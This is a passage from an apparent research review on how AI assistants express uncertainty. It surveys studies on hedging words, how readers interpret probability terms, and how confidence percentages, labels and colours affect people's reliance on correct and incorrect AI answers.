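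The rewriting step can also start from a corrected confidence signal. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, estimate confidence from the wording, the token probabilities or repeated answers, and adjust the estimate using questions with known answers. They then look up hedges that express the adjusted level and have a language model rewrite the answer with them. If answers that sound 90% sure have been right only 60% of the time, their program picks phrases that suggest about 60%.

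This reduced calibration error by up to 58% on questions like those used for the adjustment. However, a rewrite cannot separate right answers from wrong ones any better than the original signal did. Yeh and colleagues used a panel of language models to judge how confident each phrase sounds. Liu and colleagues did ask people, who found the hedges in the rewritten answers more natural and helpful than those of an earlier method, but this does not establish that readers could use them to tell which answers were right.

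## Hedging in words

A hedge that matches the model's confidence exactly can still mislead a reader who takes "probably" to mean a higher or lower probability than intended. Psychologists have long asked people what probabilities they attach to such words, and the answers vary widely.

### What "likely" means to different readers

*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies from health settings. In 24 of them, lay people put percentages on words such as "rare" or "likely". The table gives the pooled averages, with individual answers where studies reported them.

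| Word | Pooled average | Range of study averages | Range of individual answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rare | 10% | 7–21% | 0–80% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 13–27% | 0–85% |
| Possible | 43% | 37–62% | |
| Common | 59% | 34–71% | 10–100% |
| Likely | 72% | 66–94% | |
| Very likely | 84% | 75–93% | 20–100% |

European Commission guidelines for drug leaflets reserve "rare" for side effects with a probability between 0.01% and 0.1%. Lay readers, on average, take the word to mean 10%, which is at least 100 times as high. An assistant that copies the word from a leaflet may therefore alarm its user even though it has used the word correctly.

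Experts don't agree on what the words mean either. *Likely* means a probability of 66% to 90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 60% to 90% for NATO and 66% to 100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. For US intelligence agencies, it means 55% to 80%. A 95% chance is therefore *likely* only on the climate panel's scale.

Designers cannot pick a word that means 70% to everyone, but the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that one person usually reads "likely" in much the same way from one occasion to the next, although some studies dispute this and find that context matters a lot. A regular user might therefore learn what one assistant means by "likely", if the assistant used it consistently.

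The obvious remedy is to print the number next to the word. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Participants read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" get worse. For each sentence, they gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writer had in mind. The researchers scored each answer by dividing the overlap between the participant's range and the official range by the total span of the two. If a participant answers 1% to 15% and the official range is 5% to 20%, the ranges share 10 points out of a span of 19, so the score is 53%.

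The average overlap was 32% with the words alone and 66% when the official range followed the word in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". It was only 40% when the range appeared in a box as the reader pointed at the word, and 39% when the reader had a link to a table of definitions. About half the participants in those last two groups never looked at the definitions, even though the instructions mentioned them. A company that explains its assistant's terms on a help page can expect even fewer people to read the definitions.

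The test was also easy, because people in the brackets group could see the right answer and didn't have to make any decision with the information. Even so, their ranges matched the right answer only two thirds of the way.

Hedging words also encourage or discourage the reader. Wintle and colleagues describe earlier research in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of working as endorsed one whose effect was "quite uncertain", although a control group had given the two phrases the same probability. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers convey the probability more clearly. By the same logic, "it's possible that you can claim this deduction" probably encourages a taxpayer more than "it's not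 certain that you can claim this deduction", even if the odds are the same.

EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that the research uniformly criticises using words alone. Patients also seem to prefer numbers, with or without words, as most people did in 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues found on the question.

Nearly all of this research concerns the likelihood of events, such as a side effect or a war, whereas a hedge like "I'm not sure, but" concerns whether the answer is correct. An assistant can combine the two, as in "I think this side effect is rare", and the reader has to work out both how often the side effect occurs and how much to believe the statement.

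### An experiment with hedged medical answers

*I'm Not Sure, But* tested how hedges about the answer affect people's decisions. Sunnie Kim and colleagues, at Princeton University and Microsoft, recruited Americans in September 2023 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They kept 404 of 656 responses after quality checks. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, chosen because most lay people would not know the answers or find them with a quick search. Participants could use any source.

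One group had no AI. The other three saw answers attributed to a fictional search assistant. The researchers had collected these eight answers, four right and four wrong, from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. Assistants have improved greatly since then, so the results are evidence about how people read hedges, not about how often a current assistant is wrong.

One of the three groups saw plain answers that opened with "Yes" or "No". In the other two groups, a random half of the answers opened with a hedge instead. The first-person hedges were similar to "I'm not sure, but it seems to me that", and the impersonal ones were similar to "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of the text was identical.

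| Measure | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Agreement with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |

First-person hedges made participants more accurate and less likely to agree with the assistant, believe its answers or want to use it again. All four differences from the group that saw plain answers were statistically significant, while impersonal hedges produced no significant differences on these measures. The groups barely differed in how able, honest and well-meaning they rated the system.

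The people without AI did best and were also faster, taking 1.6 minutes per question against 2.1 for those with plain answers. Of the people without AI, 93% searched the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw plain answers. But their advantage depends on the assistant being wrong half the time. On questions the AI got right, 88.5% of final answers were correct in the group with plain answers and 77.9% in the group without AI. On questions it got wrong, the figures were 33.0% and 64.7%. Reweighting these figures shows that access to the AI would have improved accuracy if it had been right on more than about 75% of the questions.

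Kim and colleagues also separated hedged answers from plain ones within the two groups that saw both. The table gives the share of participants' final answers that were correct:

| Group | AI right, plain | AI right, hedged | AI wrong, plain | AI wrong, hedged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First-person hedges | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal hedges | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

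Hedging a wrong answer helped some participants avoid the error, but those shown the hedged answer still did worse than people who had never seen it. Hedging also led some participants to abandon right answers, with a loss of almost 12 percentage points when the wording was impersonal. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because they come from an exploratory analysis in which each person contributed about two answers of each kind.

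Participants in the first-person group also reported doing their own internet search more often for hedged answers (34%) than for plain ones (23%). Logged clicks on the assistant's own links did not rise (10% for hedged answers and 14% for plain ones, a difference that could be due to chance). People may have preferred to search elsewhere when the assistant sounded unsure, or they may have overstated how much they checked.

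The yes-or-no format probably makes hedging look more helpful than it is, because anyone who rejects a wrong "yes" is automatically right. With four options, a person who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one among the other three. In the multiple-choice experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, people who chose a different answer from the model's were right only a third of the time. Most real questions about health or money are even harder, because they come with no list of options.

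### What random hedges can show

The hedges appeared on answers at random, so they did not indicate which answers were wrong, and the researchers can attribute any change in behaviour to the phrase itself. If the assistant had hedged mainly on hard questions, they could not have separated the effect of the hedge from that of the difficulty.

The design cannot show how much a well-targeted hedge would help, but the split figures allow a rough estimate. Let *w* be the chance that an answer is wrong. An impersonal hedge raised accuracy by 15.2 points on wrong answers and lowered it by 11.7 on right ones, so it helps when

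15.2 × *w* > 11.7 × (1 − *w*),

which means when *w* is above 43%. For first-person hedges the gain was 8.4 points and the loss 3.0, and the threshold is 26%. By these figures, an assistant that is right 90% of the time and hedges at random would make its users slightly less accurate with either wording. It would do better to save hedges for answers that are quite likely to be wrong.

The thresholds depend on the assumption that all mistakes are equally harmful. If following a wrong dose does more harm than rejecting a right one, the assistant should hedge at a lower risk of error. The thresholds also depend on the assumption that people would respond to an informative hedge as they did to a random one. Participants who checked their answers would have found the hedged ones right as often as the plain ones, so they could only have learned to ignore the hedges. If hedges were informative,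 users might learn to respond to them more strongly, which would increase both the benefit of hedging wrong answers and the harm of hedging right ones.

### Is first-person doubt better?

The experiment provides only thin evidence that an assistant should say "I'm not sure" rather than "it's not clear", though readers often draw that conclusion from it. Only the first-person hedges differed significantly from plain answers in accuracy, but the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly from each other in accuracy or agreement. They differed significantly only in participants' willingness to use the system, which was lower with the first-person hedges.

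Within each group, the difference in agreement between plain and hedged answers was in fact larger for impersonal hedges. An impersonal hedge cut agreement with the answer from 84.7% to 70.9%. A first-person hedge cut it from 79.5% to 73.4%, which could be chance. First-person hedges seem to have made people warier of the assistant in general. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, participants in the first-person group were still right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. More than half of the apparent gain on wrong answers was therefore present on answers without any hedge.

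Participants' explanations fit this reading. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 21% of those who saw first-person hedges blamed the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question (52% against 41%). General wariness is useful when half the answers are wrong. But if an assistant is usually right and hedges in the right places, its designer would want people to doubt the hedged answers and keep using the others, and impersonal wording may suit that better.

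Marketing research that Kim and colleagues drew on found first-person hedges such as "I feel like" more persuasive than impersonal ones such as "it feels like", which also complicates the claim. Kim and colleagues suggest that the first person amplifies any message it carries, so it strengthens a warning but could equally strengthen an unjustified claim. That would fit both results, but it gives designers no reason to prefer the first person in general.

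A personal voice also has risks. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants agreed more often with a warm chatbot, specifically when it gave wrong information, even though 87% of them used at least one fact-checking tool during the experiment. Some who trusted the chatbot highly checked its claims by asking the same chatbot. The study varied warmth and not hedges, but if an assistant expresses its doubts the way a friend would, the friendliness could easily restore some of the agreement that the doubts reduce.

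The strength of the hedge may matter more than the pronoun. In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty*, Xu, Song and Lee (2025) had 156 people play Codenames, a game in which players guess which words on a board match a clue. The players received simulated language-model advice that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty gave the best results for trust, satisfaction and performance, whether or not the advice was accurate.

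Moderate wording worked best for both the accurate and the inaccurate assistant, which is odd if people treat wording as information about accuracy. Confident wording should then work best for an accurate assistant and doubtful wording for an inaccurate one. The result suggests that moderate wording helped for some other reason, perhaps because it kept players thinking without leading them to dismiss the advice. Xu and colleagues recommend balanced wording but put accuracy first, especially for difficult tasks.

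Both hedges in the medical experiment were fairly strong, since they opened by denying certainty. The experiment therefore can't show whether a mild "probably" would have led people to keep more of the right answers while still warning them about the wrong ones. The word game doesn't settle this question for medicine either, because a medical mistake is more serious than losing a round.

### The same hedge in a different setting

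Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *REL-A.I.*, tested whether a phrase has the same effect in different contexts. Participants saw a quiz question and only the opening of the AI's reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", then chose to rely on the unseen answer or to look it up later. Relying on a right answer won points, relying on a wrong one lost points, and looking it up scored zero. Each of the three experiments had 50 new participants.

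When people had only the phrase to go on, in one experiment they relied on 95% of answers with a confident opening and 10% of those with a doubtful one. That gap is far larger than in the medical experiment, where a hedge moved agreement by 6 to 14 points. People evidently understand hedges, but a hedge influences them much less when a full and plausible answer follows it. The quiz also made it easy to act on doubt, because participants could look something up without losing points or making any effort.

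The same experiment compared two agents. One mixed confident phrases with moderate ones like "I think it's", and the other mixed the same moderate phrases with doubtful ones. Participants relied on the moderate phrases about five percentage points more often when the doubtful agent used them. "I'm pretty sure" seems to convey more confidence when the speaker is rarely certain than when the speaker usually is. Users could therefore rely on two assistants to different degrees even if both say "I think" for answers that are equally likely to be right.

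Reliance also varied by subject. People relied on moderately confident answers 58.5% of the time in college mathematics and 49.6% in law, and on doubtful answers 14.6% and 7.3% of the time, respectively. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people still think of computers as good at calculation, although a language model does not work like a calculator. If so, how users respond to the same hedge depends partly on old beliefs about machines, which may be wrong for the assistant they are using.

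Greetings had a smaller effect. Adding "I'm happy to help!" before the phrase raised reliance by about three points, and the average increase across five greetings was under two points. The paper also reports a 30% difference in reliance between people who saw the greeting agent as more competent and those who saw it as less competent. This is a correlation, so people who already wanted to rely on the agent may have rated it as more competent.

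*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models express doubt, finds that conversational context and subject also strongly influence the wording they use. Testing a hedge on trivia questions therefore doesn't show a designer how the model will use it in a conversation about a tenancy dispute, or how the tenant will read it.

### Hedges in other languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, compared hedges in several languages. They first prompted three models from 2024 to answer exam questions with an expression of confidence or doubt. GPT-4o mostly followed the habits of each language's speakers. In Japanese, 59% of its expressions were weak ones such as "I think" or "maybe", compared with at most 4% in English. In Mandarin, 80% were strong.

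The researchers recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese to play a version of the same quiz, half of it in English. The Japanese speakers relied more on the AI in Japanese than in English at every level of expressed confidence, including when the AI hedged. Listeners seem to learn less from a hedge in a language where people hedge out of habit or politeness.

Rathi and colleagues estimated the risk that people rely on a strongly worded answer that is wrong. They multiplied the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong by the rate at which people relied on strong wording. For GPT-4o, their estimate was 7.5% in English (11.3% × 66.3%) and 11.7% in Japanese (14.9% × 78.9%), or about 1.6 times as high in Japanese.

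But the calculation gives the risk per strongly worded answer, and GPT-4o may give fewer of those in Japanese. In English, 42% of its expressions were strong, so about 3.1 of every 100 answers would be strongly worded, wrong and relied on. In Japanese, at most 41% were strong, so the number would be 4.8 or less, and it would be lower than in English if the share of strong expressions were below about 27%. The calculation also combines errors on exam questions with reliance on geography trivia. The finding that the same people discount hedges more in Japanese does not depend on this calculation, and it is enough to show that translating an assistant's English hedges will not reproduce their effect.

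### When every answer carries a hedge

Readers learn something from a hedge only if other answers lack it. A cautious company may still be tempted to hedge every answer, because each hedge looks harmless on its own and the company can point to it if the answer turns out to be wrong.

The worked example with 60 "high" and 40 "low" answers, in its version where a wrong answer costs $50, shows what the reader loses. Suppose the assistant hedges the "low" answers, then extends the hedge to half of the "high" ones, and finally to all of them, while the user checks whatever is hedged:

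| Answers with a hedge | Share of hedged answers that are right | Total cost to the user |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 40% | $700 |
| 70 | 61% | $850 |
| 100 | 70% | $1,000 |

If an assistant hedges every answer, the user has to check everything, just as they would with no confidence signal. Few people would keep doing that. A user who stops noticing the hedges and follows every answer pays $1,500.

Hedging only the "low" answers also works better for people who can't check perfectly, judging by the effects that Kim and colleagues measured. An impersonal hedge on only the 40 "low" answers would correct about 3.6 wrong decisions and make about 1.9 right ones wrong. On all 100 answers, it would correct about 4.6 and make about 8.2 wrong, leaving users less accurate than with no hedges. First-person hedges would produce a net gain of about 0.4 correct decisions if used on all 100 answers, and about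 1.5 if used on only the "low" ones.

Constant doubt also puts people off. In the quiz with two agents, participants rated the doubtful agent 2.45 out of 5 for competence and the confident one 3.35. 40% wanted to work with the doubtful agent again, compared with 74% for the confident one. Participants never saw an answer from either agent, so they judged on tone alone. An assistant that hedges everything could lose users to a more confident rival that is no more accurate.

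Users who stay may get used to the hedging. Participants who heard mostly doubt began to treat "I'm pretty sure" as a strong statement, and Japanese speakers gave less weight to hedges in the language where hedges are more common. An assistant that hedges routinely would then need stronger and stronger words to convey a real warning. Some readers also distrust the AI's reasons for hedging. One participant in the medical experiment thought that the AI hedged to escape responsibility for being wrong. Someone who believes that has little reason to check an answer because it is hedged.

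## Percentages, labels and confidence bars

A percentage is less vague than words because 85% is the same number for everyone, but a reader who sees "85% confident" under an answer still has to work out what the 85% refers to. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, people tend to prefer numbers when they receive uncertain information and words when they give it.

### What "85% confident" means

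Designers normally use a label such as "85%" to mean that the answer has an 85% chance of being right. Like any claim about calibration, this describes a group of answers rather than a single one, and the choice of group matters. Suppose half the answers marked 85% are about cooking and half are about medicines. If 95% of the cooking answers and 75% of the medicine answers are right, the label is perfectly calibrated overall, but a patient who asks only about medicines will find that one in four answers marked 85% is wrong. Testing calibration also takes many answers. If a developer checks 100 answers marked 85% and finds 85 right, the true rate could plausibly be from 77% to 91%, so the difference between a displayed 85% and 82% may not be meaningful.

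In March 2025, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 about mock-ups of a chatbot conversation on a drug's side effects. The mock-ups showed high confidence (for example 85%) under one reply and low confidence (30%) under the next. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the number meant. Some took it as the chance that the reply was right, and others as the share of the reply that was accurate, the agreement among sources, or how closely the reply followed its source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview.

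These readings lead to different actions. Suppose "85% confident" appears under an answer about a labetalol dose. Someone who reads it as the chance that the answer is right sees a 15% risk of a wrong dose and has a good reason to call a pharmacist. Someone who reads it as the share of the answer that is right may assume the dose is right and some minor detail is wrong. Someone who thinks the AI has verified the answer sees no reason to call.

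The number a model gives may not behave like a probability either. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated their confidence in each of four competing options. Only one option could be right, so the ratings should have added up to 100%. The average total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the researchers presented the options as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they presented them as the user's.

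Asking for a number can also make a model sound surer. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model that should have been uncertain expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in words and 80% when it answered on a numerical scale. Researchers' prompts can also mix two meanings of confidence. A prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asks for a number from 0 to 100 based on how likely the answer is to be correct, then explains that 70 means "moderately confident". A company that prints the model's reply next to a percent sign therefore implies that it knows more than it does about how likely the answer is to be correct.

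### Six formats on one screenshot

Warren and colleagues followed the interviews with an experiment in June 2025 on 5,151 US adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question correctly or incorrectly. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a 2 kg block pushed with a force of 4 newtons, or the dose of labetalol. The wrong plant answer recommended daily watering and direct sunlight. The wrong physics answer multiplied the force by the mass instead of dividing, which gave 8 instead of 2 metres per second squared.

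Under the answer, participants saw one of six things:

- a small label with high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- icons of sources, with wording in the answer that sounded confident ("Plant experts agree") or doubtful
- nothing

Participants looked at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds and rated the answer and the chatbot. The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right and asked for new ratings.

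High confidence raised perceived accuracy only from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, and being right raised it by the same amount. The two effects were independent, so a wrong answer with high confidence seemed about as accurate as a right answer with low confidence. Participants evidently couldn't judge the answers well, and the confidence signals couldn't help them because the researchers had attached high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike.

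The percentages seem to have had far less effect than they would have if readers had taken them literally. An answer with a 30% chance of being right is probably wrong, so a reader who believed the number should rate it below the midpoint of 3. People who saw percentages gave an average rating of 3.66 across the 30% and 85% answers. If the 30% answers had averaged below 3, the 85% answers would have had to average above 4.3. A gap that wide would have stood out from the other formats, but the analysis found no such difference.

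Labels and source icons produced slightly more initial trust than percentages, by 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations. No format differed significantly in trust from showing nothing. The ranking means little because the formats did not convey equivalent messages. "Low confidence" could mean 60%, which is much less worrying than 30%, and the source icons had no version that warned of low confidence. The interviewees had mostly preferred percentages, which they found more exact, although some objected that a percentage was vague unless the chatbot explained how it had calculated it.

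The differences between formats disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. On a five-point scale, trust rose by an average of 0.45 after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. Warren and colleagues report that wrong answers reduced trust more when they were confident than when they were hedged, which fits one interviewee's comment about a confident error, "I'll be very mad." But the effect was small. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 after high confidence and 0.41 after low confidence. People who saw high confidence also tended to start with a better impression, so their trust had more room to drop.

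All of these are impressions of a single screenshot. Participants didn't have to choose a dose, water a plant or decide whether to look something up, and they couldn't compare an answer labelled "high" confidence with one labelled "low" from the same chatbot. The experiment is good evidence that a confidence label has little effect on first impressions, but it didn't test how the label affects decisions.

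### Labels in a series of decisions

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) measured decisions in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* and found much larger effects. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants answered, saw advice from a simulated AI with high, medium or low confidence, and answered again. The paper calls these signals confidence scores, but participants saw no percentages, only phrases (in Italian) such as "the system is highly confident".

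The AI was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. On eight puzzles it was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, which Fregosi and colleagues call calibrated. On seven it was either right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence, which they call miscalibrated. On the remaining five its confidence was medium. The table gives their results, with 95% intervals in brackets where they report them.

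| AI's confidence | Gain in accuracy (points) | Appropriate reliance | Automation bias | Conservatism bias | Usefulness rating (1–4) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Calibrated | 20 (18–23) | 47% | 0.14 (0.09–0.21) | 0.54 (0.45–0.66) | 2.21 |
| Miscalibrated | 2 (0–4) | 25% | 0.46 (0.34–0.62) | 6.29 (4.98–7.95) | 2.09 |
| High | | 49% | 0.46 (0.34–0.62) | 0.53 (0.44–0.65) | 2.48 |
| Medium | | 43% | 0.07 (0.05–0.12) | 1.44 (1.11–1.86) | 2.24 |
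| Low | | 27% | 0.14 (0.09–0.21) | 5.96 (4.73–7.51) | 1.87 |

*Automation bias* compares how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice with how often they kept their right answer. *Conservatism bias* compares how often people stuck to a wrong answer despite right advice with how often they switched to the right one. Both are odds ratios, so a value of 1 means the bad choice was as common as the good one. The measure of appropriate reliance is broader than usual because it also counts people who were already right and became more confident when the AI agreed.

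Miscalibrated confidence removed nearly all the benefit of the advice. False confidence and false doubt both did harm, but false doubt seems to have done more. Even when the AI was confidently wrong, people who had the right answer kept it more often than they gave it up. When the AI was right but sounded doubtful, people with a wrong answer mostly ignored it. This makes sense because the puzzles were hard. People in a pilot study solved only about 26% of them alone, so participants had far more wrong answers to correct than right answers to lose. A lay user with a hard medical question is in much the same position, except that the user can often ask someone else.

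Participants also rated confident advice as more useful, by 0.61 points on a four-point scale, while calibration raised ratings by only 0.12. A company that chose its display based on users' helpfulness ratings would therefore be tempted to make the assistant sound confident.

The gap of 18 points probably overstates the effect of the labels. The calibrated and miscalibrated puzzles were different, and everyone saw them in the same order, so some may have been easier to get right with help. Advice can raise accuracy only when it is right, so if one kind of puzzle came with correct advice more often, there would be a gap even among people who ignored the labels. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge the fixed order and the use of particular puzzles as limits. The experiment also had no group that saw advice without confidence labels, so it can't show whether labels are better than no labels.

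### Percentages that are ten points off

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested confidence percentages that were somewhat too high or too low, a more realistic error than confidence that is the exact opposite of the truth. The 126 participants guessed which of three cities a photo showed, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

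| Average displayed confidence | Share of advice adopted | Gain in accuracy (points) | Participants who noticed the error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 | 29% |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 | |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 | 26% |

When the displayed confidence was ten points too high or too low, participants lost roughly 40% of the benefit. Judging from the spread of the results, the loss was about 5 points of accuracy in each case, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 8 points for the overconfident AI and 2 to 9 for the underconfident one. Most participants thought the displayed confidence was about right, and the three groups trusted the AI equally, so a survey of trust would not have detected the problem.

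Li and colleagues then tried to fix this in a second experiment with another 126 participants by disclosing whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and giving feedback on each practice question. About three quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the miscalibration. Participants accepted wrong advice from the overconfident AI less often, but they also rejected correct advice more often, and their accuracy did not improve significantly overall.

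Participants who knew that the numbers were off lost trust in the AI's predictions, even though these were right as often as before. In principle, someone who knows that the numbers run ten points too high can just subtract ten. It therefore seems better for a developer to correct the numbers before showing them than to warn users that they are off.

Earlier research with colours had found something similar. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 135 people classify blurry pictures with help from one of three image classifiers. Some participants saw only the classifier's top choice. Others saw all 16 categories in shades of green, with darker green for higher confidence.

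The colours raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% (95% interval 2% to 28%) with the best classifier and lowered them by 23% (10% to 36%) with the worst. They made no significant difference with the middle one. For someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time, the chance of being right would rise to about 73% with the best classifier and fall to about 64% with the worst. The colours also made people more likely to switch their answer with the worst classifier and less likely to switch with the best.

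Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that the worst classifier misled people because its confidence was furthest from its accuracy, but they could not separate this effect from that of its lower accuracy. The colours also showed people several alternatives instead of one, which may have led them to switch answers regardless of the confidence. Li and colleagues held accuracy at 70% and varied only the displayed confidence, so their experiment is better evidence that miscalibration alone does harm.

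### Why the results differ so much

Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers made different comparisons. Fregosi and colleagues compared confidence that matched the advice with confidence that contradicted it, and found an 18-point difference. Warren and colleagues compared formats with each other and with no confidence display. Studies that test whether people decide better with a confidence display than without one mostly find little difference.

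*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with percentages for every answer option. The AI was right on six of ten questions, and each group had 20 people. On visual puzzles, people who saw the percentages got 60.5% right, the highest score of any group. This did not differ significantly from the scores of the other groups with AI help, the lowest of which was 53.5%. Participants also rated the percentages clearer than the other additions to the AI's answer.

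On logic questions from the US law school admission test, people who saw the AI's answer with a confidence percentage got 47.0% right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the answer. The percentages made participants less likely to follow right advice (55.0% against 62.5%) and more likely to correct wrong advice (35.0% against 27.5%). Because the AI was right on six questions in ten, the first effect slightly outweighed the second. Hedging answers at random would have a similar effect, although these percentages came from the model itself.

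The percentages for the visual puzzles did contain useful information. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the answers would have been if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top option was well ahead of the next one, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, nine points higher than participants achieved. This estimate is probably optimistic because it was calculated afterwards on the same answers, but it suggests that people had trouble turning the percentages into a decision.

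To make better decisions with confidence scores, people also need some ability that the AI lacks. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that the scores helped people judge when to trust an AI but did not improve their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) explains why: people struggled with the same cases on which the AI had low confidence, so they knew when to doubt its answer but could not give a better one.

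Sometimes people judge correctly on their own, and the AI's confidence percentage supports a wrong answer. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people without medical training to judge photos of skin lesions with an AI's help. For one photo, 86% of participants correctly saw cancer at first, but the AI called the lesion benign with a raw confidence of 94%. Across all the photos, participants who saw percentages were no more likely to switch to the AI's answer when its confidence was higher, even when the researchers had calibrated the percentages. Each group had only about a dozen people, and most of the percentages were fairly high, so participants had little variation to respond to.

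The task also matters. Participants in the puzzle experiment saw an answer and a statement of confidence, with no supporting argument. The screenshots, which are closer to most chatbot answers, contained a complete reply, and the physics one included its working. Zhou and colleagues' quiz had already suggested that confidence wording has far more influence when people have no other information to judge by.

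Repeated exposure is a less convincing explanation than it first appears. Someone who has seen both "high" and "low" from the same assistant can compare them, so the labels should have more effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made repeated decisions with AI advice, and the AI's certainty accounted for 12% of the relevant variation in their confidence in their decisions (partial eta squared). In the screenshot experiment, the corresponding figure for perceived accuracy was 0.7%.

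But the raw differences were almost the same size, each about 4% of its scale's range. Confidence in the repeated decisions rose by about 0.25 on a seven-point scale, and perceived accuracy in the screenshot experiment rose by 0.15 on a five-point scale. The first effect looks larger mainly because comparing people with themselves removes the differences between generous and harsh raters, which makes an effect easier to detect.

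Feedback may matter more than repetition. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) describes a study in which participants learned after every question whether the model had been right, so they could judge its reliability without its confidence scores. The researchers warn that scores might have a larger effect on people who never learn whether the answers were right. Those people would also be the least able to notice if the scores were wrong.

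### Numbers against colours and words

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) compared formats fairly by showing the same confidence as numbers or colours and measuring what people did. Its 104 participants played customer service agents for a company that sells Wi-Fi adapters and matched ten emails to prepared replies. An AI ranked eight possible replies for each email. One group saw the AI's confidence in each reply as a decimal, such as 0.50, and the other saw it as a traffic light.

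Overall the groups did about equally well, with 92% of emails correct for numbers and 91% for colours, and they found the work about equally demanding. The interesting differences came when the AI ranked the right reply second:

| AI's confidence in its first and second choice | Traffic lights | Correct with numbers | Correct with colours |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 96% | 84% |
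| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 66% | 88% |

Markus and colleagues think the red light put people off a reply that was right, while people took a pair of yellow lights to mean that the AI couldn't decide and the choice was theirs. With numbers, one reply always scores higher, even when the gap is small. This explanation is plausible but rests on two emails. Numbers also did better on a third email, and the researchers have no explanation for that result.

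The result shows how much the cutoffs between categories matter. If "high confidence" starts at 80%, an answer at 81% gets the same label as one at 99% but a different label from one at 79%. Fregosi and colleagues chose labels because people interpret percentages inconsistently, and noted that one earlier study had treated 75% as high confidence and another had treated it as medium. Labels have this problem too, since a user who sees only "high" can't tell whether the designer counts 75% as high.

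The closest test of numbers against words used lottery tickets. In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) gave 200 people in Britain tickets that could win 200 pence and asked for the lowest price they would sell them for. One group saw the chance of winning as a number, and the other saw it as a phrase. The researchers then compared people in the two groups who understood the phrase roughly as intended.

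"Likely" still lowered the price by 23 pence compared with "75%" (95% interval roughly 3 to 44), and "about as likely as not" lowered it by 14 pence compared with "50%" (roughly 0 to 28). There was no significant difference for very low, low or very high chances. Bodenberger and Thommes attribute the lower prices to a dislike of ambiguity, since even someone who guesses that "likely" means 75% can't be sure. Users might therefore rely less on an answer if the assistant says it is "likely" to be right than if it says "75%", even when they take "likely" to mean 75%. But the participants were pricing lottery tickets rather than judging advice, and they had no reason to doubt whoever supplied the probability.

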